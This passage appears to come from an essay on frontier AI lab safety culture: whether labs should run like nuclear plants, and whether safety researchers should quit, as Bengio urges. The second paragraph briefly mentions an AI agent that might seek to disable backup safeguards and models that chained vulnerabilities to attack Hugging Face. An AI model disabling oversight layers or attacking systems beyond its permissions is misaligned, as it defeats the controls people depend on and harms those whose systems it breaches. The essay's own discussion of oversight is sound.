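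Nuclear plants use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from people who already know how to work this way, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

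OpenAI's reply lists real improvements but doesn't address the complaint that they came after the failures. The nuclear comparison also has limits. Engineers know a good deal about how pumps and valves fail, and an AI agent, unlike a broken pump, might look for a way to disable the backup. The models that attacked Hugging Face combined several vulnerabilities to reach it. Backup layers are still worth having against such a model, but a company can't assume that they will fail independently of one another.

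### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) that Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but found this almost impossible because the company was moving so fast. Days later, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

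Bengio argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of shipping the next model. He also warns staff against motivated reasoning, writing that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. He accepts that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best reason to stay. He has an interest in their decision, because his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to recruit people to build safer AI.

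Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers stay in their jobs because they fear less conscientious people would replace them. How much is lost when a researcher leaves depends on the replacement. Suppose a specialist has a 3% chance each year of preventing a serious harm, and a replacement would have a 2% chance. Staying raises that chance by one percentage point, so the specialist should leave if they could raise it by more from outside.

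That calculation works for one person, but Bengio is addressing everyone. If most experienced evaluators left at once, the company might not find comparable replacements and could release its next model after weaker testing. Executives would also be left with the advisers least inclined to object. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers measured the model's faults and someone senior argued that those faults mattered.

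Bengio's case is much stronger for people like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. If enough of them left, development might slow down, and the company would still be just as able to detect danger. For safety staff, the strength of the case depends on whether anyone still listens to them. An evaluator has good reason to stay if their results regularly delay or change a release, but much less if their work mainly reassures the public.

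Staff who leave can also keep access. Benton was moving to METR, whose staff can see much of what Anthropic's risk teams see and can publish findings that Anthropic doesn't like. But METR can take only a few people, and it has access only as long as the companies agree.

People who decide to stay can write down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company going against their team's advice on a release for a second time without explaining why. This can protect them against the motivated reasoning Bengio describes.
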